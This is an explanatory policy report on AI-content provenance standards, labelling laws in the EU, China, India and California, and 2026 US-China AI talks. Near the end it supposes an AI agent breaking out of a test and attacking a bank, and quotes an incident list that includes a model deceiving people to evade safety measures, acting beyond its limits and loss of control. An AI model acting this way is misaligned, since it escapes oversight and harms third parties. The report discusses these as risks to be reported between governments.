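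Audits of what people post find worse results, because they include content from tools that leave no mark. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 automated TikTok accounts in 20 languages for a month. The accounts published more than 43,000 posts, mostly made with AI, which received 4.5 billion views. TikTok labelled less than 1.38 per cent of this content. Some creators added their own labels, but 55 per cent of the AI content had no label.

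Advertisers disclose even less, according to a study described in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. It flagged AI media in 3,379 files, one in eleven of the total, and found a disclosure in only two of them. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and its detector must have made some mistakes. But even if half of the flags were wrong and both disclosures were in correctly flagged files, only about one in 850 of those files would have carried a disclosure.

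TikTok reports that it had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026, when it joined the steering committee (C2PA, 2026). The total includes labels from creators and watermarks as well as Content Credentials. It can't be converted into a success rate without the number of AI posts that TikTok missed.

### What a label does for viewers

The Post reported that Arosha Bandara of the Open University in Britain and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found labels were effective at telling people that content was fake. But viewers have to notice them, and in an audit of search results, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that TikTok users' disclosures often disappeared in long lists of hashtags.

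Few people look at the details behind a label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of content over 29 days in October 2024. They tapped or otherwise acted on the label for fewer than 6 million of those pieces, or fewer than one in sixty. A long signed history is therefore mainly useful to journalists and investigators, while ordinary viewers depend on the short label.

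Patchy labelling may also make people too confident that unlabelled posts are real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". Suppose AI made 20 of the 100 posts in someone's feed. At Instagram's rate in the March audit, the platform would label about three, leaving 17 AI-generated posts among the 97 unlabelled ones. The chance that an unlabelled post came from AI would fall only from 20 per cent to 18. At LinkedIn's rate it would fall to 8 per cent. A viewer who assumed that unlabelled posts were real would be wrong fairly often on either platform.

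### Faults in the standard itself

In April 2026 Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they called the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team, which included university researchers and a member of the US National Security Agency, concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

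In their clearest example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's *FAQs* states that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which is infeasible. The photographer didn't need to break any cryptography, because a genuine camera supplied the signature.

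C2PA recommends that tools record at the time of signing whether the certificate is valid. This doesn't help if the manufacturer discovers a problem later, since the record will still show that the certificate was valid at signing. Verification tools need to check whether the certificate has since been revoked, but the standard makes that check optional.

Certificates also expire. An image signed by the Arizona secretary of state's office in a pilot project passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA had already told critics that a trusted time-stamp keeps the record valid by showing that the signature dates from before the expiry. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the time-stamp without detection. If they are right, this weakens C2PA's solution to expiry.

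C2PA also distinguishes its specification from products that implement it badly, and it set up a conformance programme to deal with those products. But Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that companies vouch for their own products in the first phase, because auditing is complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues want independent audits instead. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 (January 2026) but none in version 2.4 (April 2026).

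### Who decides which signers to trust

Anyone can write records in C2PA's format, so a viewer's app needs a way to tell a known camera maker from an unknown source. C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate authorities, which issue certificates to products that have passed C2PA's programme. Early members include two American companies, DigiCert and SSL.com. C2PA froze its older, interim list on 1 January 2026.

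C2PA is a private organisation with considerable power over products from every country. Its steering committee has 11 members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and now TikTok. A small camera maker in Indonesia could implement the standard without joining, but to appear as a trusted signer it would need to sign a legal agreement with C2PA, submit evidence and pay a certificate authority.

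C2PA replies that the programme is open to everyone and that its list need not be the only one. Apps can use other lists, and users could keep their own. The IPTC already runs a list of news publishers whose identity it has verified, including Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Governments that distrust an American-based list could set up their own in the same way, but a picture might then appear as trusted in one country and unknown in another.

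### Progress through ISO and the ITU's group

Adoption by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would give national standards bodies a formal say in the standard's text. It would also matter for trade, because under World Trade Organization rules, governments are generally expected to base technical regulations on international standards where they exist.

C2PA's text entered ISO's fast-track procedure as draft standard 22144. A favourable vote would have sent it straight to publication, according to *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, published by the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T). ASIS&T voted no, mainly because some references to other standards were out of date, though it thought the technical details were fine. *Authenticity of information*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, now lists the text as a committee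 draft, one stage earlier than before. The project began in October 2024, and C2PA has released new versions since, so an ISO edition could be out of date when it appears.

Other standards bodies are working on the same problem. The JPEG committee, which maintains the common image format, has its own JPEG Trust standards, including a part on watermarks. In July 2026 its video counterpart, MPEG, called for proposals on marking authenticity and provenance (Multimedia Communication, *MPEG news*, 2026). In November SMPTE, the main engineering society for film and television, published a report on requirements and possible new standards (Priestley, *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity*, 2026).

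The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, tries to keep these efforts compatible. After a workshop in Geneva in May 2024, it set up a group on AI and multimedia authenticity with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the group aims to provide a forum, map existing standards and find gaps. C2PA and JPEG are part of the group's management. The group has published a map of the standards for provenance, watermarks, identifiers and rights declarations. None of this work involves approving signers or making platforms keep records, the two points where the system fails most often.

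### Chinese companies and tools that leave no mark

The ITU's group has one advantage over C2PA as a place for governments to meet, which is that a Chinese government institute takes part. A report by IEC, ISO and ITU lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, among the participants. C2PA's main link to China is TikTok, which the Beijing company ByteDance created. Chinese law requires AI generators to apply a different set of marks, so an app that reads only Content Credentials could show no provenance information for a Chinese picture that fully complies with that law. Translating between the two formats would solve much of this problem without requiring either side to adopt the other's trust list.

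It would not help when people run open-weight models on their own computers and leave the marking out. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that provenance schemes fail in this case. Companies can also leave the marking out of their own services. When the Post tested Sora, the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

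Supporters of C2PA have therefore begun to put more emphasis on proving that real footage is real. If viewers expect a mark on genuine footage, forgers gain little by leaving it out. Participants at a 2026 summit in Tokyo discussed the Ukrainian public broadcaster's experience with wartime disinformation. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, sees the standard's role shifting from exposing fakes to confirming that recordings are genuine. In October 2026, the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own material.

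Cameras are central to this approach. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs each picture as it is taken and can check that the subject was three-dimensional, to stop people passing off a photograph of a screen as a real scene. As of December 2026 it covered still pictures but not video, which is a serious gap because much disinformation is video.

### People who need to stay anonymous

If viewers come to expect records on real footage, people who can't safely provide one will find it harder to be believed. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which such media count for less. But it cannot prevent viewers from trusting such media less, and the value of the new approach depends partly on their doing so.

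A record could also help a government find the person who filmed a police beating, because it may contain the time, the place and the camera model. If a camera used the same certificate for every picture, an investigator could link an anonymous photograph to one the owner had published under her own name.

C2PA responds that its core standard does not identify people. The certificate belongs to a product, and a name appears only if someone uses an optional extension such as CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, which ties a named person or organisation to a file. In the explainer's example, a human rights defender films police violence and gives the footage to an organisation, which removes the information about the defender, signs the new version and offers it as evidence. The defender still has to trust that organisation, and the footage is most dangerous before the organisation receives it.

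Some privacy protections have made the records less secure. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the signed part of the file, which lets people remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. C2PA also made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because an online query can reveal to a certificate authority what somebody is viewing. The researchers argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would avoid this, but the standard forbids them. They also propose using additional signatures to handle deletions. Both proposals seem better than accepting weaker security.

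The harder problem is that governments can require identifying information that C2PA leaves optional. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes hiding user-identifying information in every generated picture so that investigators can trace harmful ones. The tracing is meant to be controlled, but who controls it would depend on the country. A government that wanted to find its critics could require generators and cameras to use the same technique, and the mark would still be readable after the picture left the country.

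## Labelling laws for AI-generated content in the EU, China and India

C2PA can publish a format for provenance records but cannot make anyone use it. Some form of marking became compulsory in China in September 2025, in India in February 2026 and in the EU in August 2026. The three sets of rules divide responsibility for marking differently among the company that offers an AI generator, the person who uses it and the platform that shows the result.

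### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which offer AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers must tell the public when they publish a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act covers any provider that offers its system in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

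These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start marking, but gave deployers no extra time. The marking duty now covers both old and new generators.

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but does not name a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, fill in the details. Their code is voluntary. Providers who sign it agree to:

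- mark most images, audio and video twice, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements;
- test whether the marks and detectors together survive compression, cropping, screenshots and even printing and scanning;
- watermark plain text, which cannot carry metadata, if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words);
- offer a detector, free of charge to most users;
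- make their watermark detectors work with other companies' by 2 February 2027, for example by adding a public "signpost" to each file that identifies the right detector.

At present, fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn, as the IPTC (2026) points out.

Deployers who sign the code agree to put a visible label with the capital letters "AI" on deepfakes, and they can use a free EU icon. On a video, the label must appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. In a film or a work of satire, it can go somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits.

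The Act contains no general ban on removing marks. Providers who sign the code promise to preserve existing metadata in marked files that users feed into their generators, to forbid users from stripping marks, and not to sell tools for doing so. For open-source systems, a warning in the documentation is enough. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, although metadata is most often lost on platforms. The separate Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate and lists deepfake labels as one possible measure, but this duty is much less definite.

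Article 50 exempts AI tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Private individuals who make a deepfake for fun are not deployers, so they do not have to disclose it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for smaller companies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The Commission's AI Office can also inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties until they comply.

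Signing the code does not protect a company from these fines. The European Commission (2026) calls it a "legally certain pathway" to compliance, but the Digital Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, and Bontcheva and colleagues write that following their code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The official guidelines on Article 50 came late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, and states that the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted in all EU languages. By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and offered translations.

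### China's visible and hidden labels

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and three other agencies announced the country's labelling measures in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists the Ministry of Public Security among them. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the measures, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

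China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (English translation in AGORA, 2025) distinguish between explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's metadata. The company that runs the generator must add an implicit label to every file, identifying the content as AI-generated and giving the company's name or code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Services that could mislead the public, such as those that imitate voices or swap faces, must also add explicit labels.

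The national standard requires the label's lettering in a picture or video to be at least 5 per cent as high as the shorter side of the image, and a video must show the label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can use a spoken notice or the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code.

Platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload and then choose between three notices:

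1. If the file has an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If it has no such label but the uploader declares that AI made it, the notice states that the content might be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and another reference number to the metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and, if so, check their labelling documents.

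Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or supply tools for doing so. A company may leave out the visible label only if a user asks for a file without it. The company must then explain that the user is responsible for labelling and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The hidden label is still required.

Regulators punish violations of the measures, which set no fines of their own, under other laws. Penalties range from warnings and fines to suspending a service. Regulators can also check companies before launch, because providers have to submit their labelling arrangements when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment.

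Large Chinese companies quickly took formal steps to comply. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported in the first week that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. In February 2026 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the CAC enforces the rules, but they don't measure what share of AI content on Chinese platforms carries a label.

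### India's amended IT rules

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published amendments to its IT rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Chinese companies had nearly six months to prepare for China's labelling rules. The Indian rules apply to "intermediaries", which covers social media platforms and services that let people create synthetic media.

India's rules cover audio, pictures and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They exclude text on its own. They also exclude routine edits such as colour correction and compression, good-faith work on documents and training materials, and changes that improve accessibility, as long as none of these creates a false record or distorts the original.

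In India, a service that generates synthetic media must give it a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. As far as technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier, so that others can tell which service made the content. It must not let users remove or suppress any of these. A draft from October 2025 would have required visible labels to cover at least 10 per cent of the picture, but the government dropped that figure.

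Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic content. Some content is unlawful even with a label, and services must take technical measures to prevent people from making child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, false documents and deceptive portrayals of real people.

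The main penalty in India is the loss of "safe harbour", which normally protects an intermediary from legal liability for what its users post. The consequences depend on what users posted and whether anyone sues or prosecutes. This may deter a large platform with hundreds of millions of Indian users more than a fixed fine would, but a small generator that hosts no content has less to lose. The same amendments cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three, which leaves platforms little time to question an order.

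### California in place of a national American rule

The United States has no national labelling law for AI-generated media, but California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

The company must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free detector and let users add a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text, and it exempts services that provide only games, films or television programmes that their users did not create.

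The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A business that licenses the generator from its provider must keep this function, and the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled the function. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that continues for a year costs about $1.8 million. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance information they find in a file, and must not knowingly strip it.

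Few large AI companies can ignore California, so a law there may affect products throughout the country. But a state law is less secure than a national law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### One advertisement under three laws

Suppose a cosmetics company in Milan uses an American AI generator to make a vertical video of a famous actress praising a face cream at a party that never took place. The actress has agreed to the use of her likeness. The company posts the video on Instagram in Italy, Douyin in China and YouTube in India.

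In Italy, the generator's maker has to mark the file, and the cosmetics company has to label the video as a deepfake. The label is required even with the actress's consent, because viewers could still think she attended the party. Article 50 does not require Instagram to display anything.

The generator's maker does not offer its service in China, so the file probably reaches Douyin without the metadata field that the Chinese standard prescribes. The cosmetics company has to declare that the video is AI-generated. Douyin then tells viewers that it *might* be, even though the file may contain a signed American record that AI made it. If the cosmetics company had used a Chinese generator, Douyin would have told viewers that the video is AI-generated.

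In India, YouTube asks the company whether the video is synthetic and has to check the answer. Checking is much easier if YouTube can read the signed record.

| Mark or duty | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record with the generator's name, the date and a unique number | One of the two marks in the code | Not enough without the national metadata field | Probably enough for the hidden mark | Probably enough for the hidden mark |
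| Invisible watermark | The other mark in the code | Encouraged | Possible, if it identifies the service | Possible, if it carries the required details |
| Visible label on this video | Required | Required, with set wording and size | Required | The user's choice |
| Platform must inform viewers | Not under Article 50 | Yes | Yes, if it has over 5 million users | From 2027 |

A single visible label could satisfy all of these laws. The Chinese standard requires "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". In a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the lettering must be at least 54 pixels tall. A label that stayed on screen throughout, with a large "AI" above the words "generated" and 生成, would meet the Chinese design rules and the European code, and very likely India's requirement that labels be prominent. India's abandoned draft would have been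 harder to meet, because it required the label to cover 10 per cent of the picture, which in this video is a full-width band 192 pixels high.

No single hidden mark meets the rules of every market. The IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the European code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. A C2PA record could also contain the details required by California and probably those required by India. China's metadata field is separate, but a generator could write that field first and then sign the whole file. The file would then have valid marks for every market when the company downloads it.

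When the video reaches Douyin, Chinese law requires the platform to write its own code and reference number into the metadata. This changes the file, so the C2PA hash would normally no longer match. If someone then copied the video from Douyin to a European site, a checking tool could report it as altered, even though Douyin had only added the metadata the law requires. To avoid this, Douyin could add a new C2PA signature, or the two standards could agree on a part of the file that the hash leaves out. Both solutions are technically modest but would need Chinese and Western companies to coordinate.

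### What the early European figures show

About 190 organisations had signed the European code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's updated list shows 95 signatories to the section for providers and 192 to the section for deployers, with many organisations signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. ByteDance, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but the law still applies to them if they offer generators in the EU. About half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, recently founded companies. The list also includes the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

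Companies that sign have only promised to act. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from Claude, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Anthropic's explanation is evidence that at least one large company is changing its product, but it is little evidence about the others.

The figures also measure the part of the system that was already working best. Instagram did worst in Indicator's audit of March 2026. Its owner, Meta, has since signed the providers' section, which covers the marks Meta's generators put into files but not the labels Instagram shows its users. If Indicator repeated the audit and found better marks in Meta's files but no more labels on Instagram, Meta could still be complying with Article 50. China and India put the labelling duty on platforms, which seems a better way to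 reach ordinary viewers. However, platforms that fear punishment may also label or remove too much.

### Transparency and tracing

The European Commission says the EU's labelling rules are meant to foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, a label shows that a video is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. Under their code, providers who choose to log content may log only what the generator produced, must give users control over the logs, and have no general duty to keep prompts.

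China's stated aims are similar to the EU's. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* (2025) quotes a CAC official who mentioned the healthy development of AI, citizens' legitimate rights and the public interest. Chinese viewers need protection from fraudulent videos as much as Europeans do. But the measures also help the authorities find out who made a piece of content. They instruct companies to share label information to combat crime, and police officials helped issue them.

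China's hidden label makes it easier to trace content to the user who made it, although it does not name them. An investigator who finds an unwelcome satirical video can read the company's code and the reference number in its metadata, then ask the company which account produced it. Earlier Chinese rules require such services to verify their users' identities, so the investigator can then identify the person behind the account. The Chinese government censors political speech, and it can use this procedure against critics as well as fraudsters.

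India has elements of both approaches. Its labels inform viewers, but under its rules, users are also warned that a platform may reveal a violator's identity to the victim where the law allows. Platforms must also remove content very quickly on government orders.

### Common standards without a common purpose

The best argument that governments could share a technical standard is that much of the difference in their purposes comes from rules and records outside the labelled file. California and China both require a unique identifier, but California's law does not make companies verify their users' identities, and it forbids companies' detection tools to reveal personal information found in a file. The same kind of identifier can therefore support tracing in one place and simple authentication in another, depending on what records the company keeps and who can demand them.

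Passports are a useful precedent. States that disagree about privacy and freedom of movement all follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's format. This lets a border officer in one country read a passport from another without requiring governments to agree on what each does with the information.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make the formats compatible. A Chinese developer that sells a video generator in Europe has to meet both Chinese and European rules, and producing one file that satisfies both would be cheaper. The laws already share the same basic approach, with visible labels for people and hidden marks for software. Engineers from both sides could work on the details in the ITU's group on authenticity standards.

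Deciding which metadata fields are compulsory partly decides what labelling is for. A global standard that required a reference number in every file would build a means of tracing into generators everywhere, including in countries that had not asked for it. Even within Europe, people disagree about what information is too personal to include. During the drafting of the European code, WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, warned that what counts as personal data in signed metadata is "genuinely contested". It expected companies to handle the matter inconsistently without explicit guidance. The final code tells companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any extra metadata they add, unless it is strictly necessary or a user requests it. In those cases, the code encourages them to keep the information separate from the AI mark.

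Rules on removing labels are harder to reconcile. If a source has partly altered a video with AI, for example to hide a face, a human rights group may need to delete identifying details from the metadata before publishing it. The European code allows changes to metadata for legitimate purposes. India's rules forbid services to let users remove the permanent metadata or identifier, and in China officials could consider the deletion malicious. A technical standard has to either allow such deletions or treat them as tampering, and engineers cannot make that choice without taking a position on what the label is for.

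Governments could probably agree on a smaller common core consisting of a statement that AI made or altered the content and a way to find the right detector. Identifiers could go in a separate part of the file that each country regulates as it likes and that people can remove without breaking the rest. The signpost in the European code would be a good place to start, because it directs software to a detector without revealing anything about the person who made the video.

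## The US-China and United Nations talks on AI in 2026

Chinese and Western engineers already discuss labels for AI-made media in the ITU's group on authenticity. Their governments have less experience discussing AI. American and Chinese officials held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, and there was no second round under President Biden. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) describes one firmer result from that period, an agreement to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons.

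Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### From Beijing to Washington

At the May meeting, the US and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed four days after the visit (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Specialists consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, by Stanford University's DigiChina project, considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. But a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising".

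US and Chinese economic officials met in New York the weekend before the September summit. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats. At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government expected it "in November".

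Neither announcement mentions chips, compute or content provenance in its AI section. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh item. The fifth item extends the results of the October 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, including the truce in which Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its new rare earth controls. Export controls were therefore part of the September deal, but the two governments treated them as a trade matter, separate from AI safety.

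CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel would carry

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations for the US-China dialogue, said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken out of a test and is attacking a Chinese bank's computers. The bank's security staff can see that the attack comes from the United States but not that it is an accident. A quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from treating it as deliberate.

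However, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

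GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a definition. A critical incident could include:

- someone copying a model's weights without permission;
- an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm;
- a failure of the safeguards against biological misuse;
- a model deceiving people to get around safety measures, or acting outside its intended limits;
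- a significant loss of control.

Companies would report such incidents within about 72 hours. The list suits a national regulator, but only some of it suits a channel between rival governments. If an American company's model weights are stolen, Chinese intelligence will be among the suspects, and Washington is unlikely to tell Beijing what it knows. A 72-hour deadline is also far too slow for an attack in progress. The White House can only warn China about incidents it has heard of, and the American reporting duties the piece mentions come from state laws in California and New York.

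The United States and the Soviet Union had similar problems. They set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The Shenzhen meeting

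On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". On 16 November the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining the term. *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, describes a weaker commitment to work out joint safety measures later.

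Trump still objected to regulation. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned at the talks that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a president can oppose worldwide rules and still accept a few arrangements with his main rival, particularly if they don't bind American companies.

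Bessent considered another understanding one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne reports that he described it in more than one way in a television interview the next day. First he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who launches a swarm of drones that choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but probably break the first. The second would constrain armed forces much less, because generals already expect to approve major operations.

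| Subject | Who announced or described it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | Its members and agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Which incidents count, who answers |
| Joint safety measures | President Trump | What the measures are |
| Humans in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Which decisions, and how to check |

It is unclear whether the new dialogue met separately in November. The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange both governments had promised.

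The understanding on military decisions would be very hard to verify. Satellites and chip registers cannot detect whether a human approved a decision, and neither government would let the other read its command software. The understanding may still be useful, because officers who want to keep a person in charge can cite it in domestic debates. But it does not limit how much compute either country uses or what its companies train.

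### Whether chip controls prevent an agreement

Some argue that export controls destroy the trust an AI agreement needs. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that China has complained for years that American controls hold back its companies. If Chinese officials believe Washington wants to keep their country permanently behind, they will suspect that any proposal to cap training runs or track chips serves the same purpose. China's internet regulator reacted this way in 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about tracking features that American lawmakers wanted in exported chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the November rule as one of several strains on the improved relationship.

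So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Washington tightened them in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi agreed to the talks later held in Geneva. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The leaders still agreed to an AI dialogue. In November, China's foreign ministry condemned the remote access rule two days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

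Disputes over Taiwan have done more damage to talks than disputes over chips have. China cut off several military contacts and suspended climate talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022. It also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. Beijing is clearly willing to walk out of talks in protest, but it has not done so over chips.

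This evidence shows that export controls do not make dialogue impossible. It is much weaker on whether they make a serious agreement impossible, because neither side has yet had to give anything up. An incident channel needs only a few paid staff, whereas a limit on training would require each country to admit inspectors or trust the other's declarations. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

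### Whether controls give Washington leverage

The opposite view is that China will accept limits only if it gets something in return, and that access to American chips is what Washington has to offer. This is plausible, because cloud companies delayed or cancelled billions of dollars of business after the remote access rule came out, which suggests that the rule restricts something Chinese companies want.

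But Washington has so far used its leverage for other purposes. It suspended the Affiliates Rule to obtain rare earths, and none of its conditions for selling the H200 required China to test its models or report large training runs. Chinese companies ordered few H200s anyway.

Using the controls as leverage also conflicts with their other main purpose, which is to keep China behind. Beijing has reason to make concessions for better chips only if it believes Washington would sell them, and selling them would let Chinese laboratories catch up somewhat. Supporters of the controls often claim both benefits, but Washington can't permanently withhold a given chip and also offer it in exchange for concessions.

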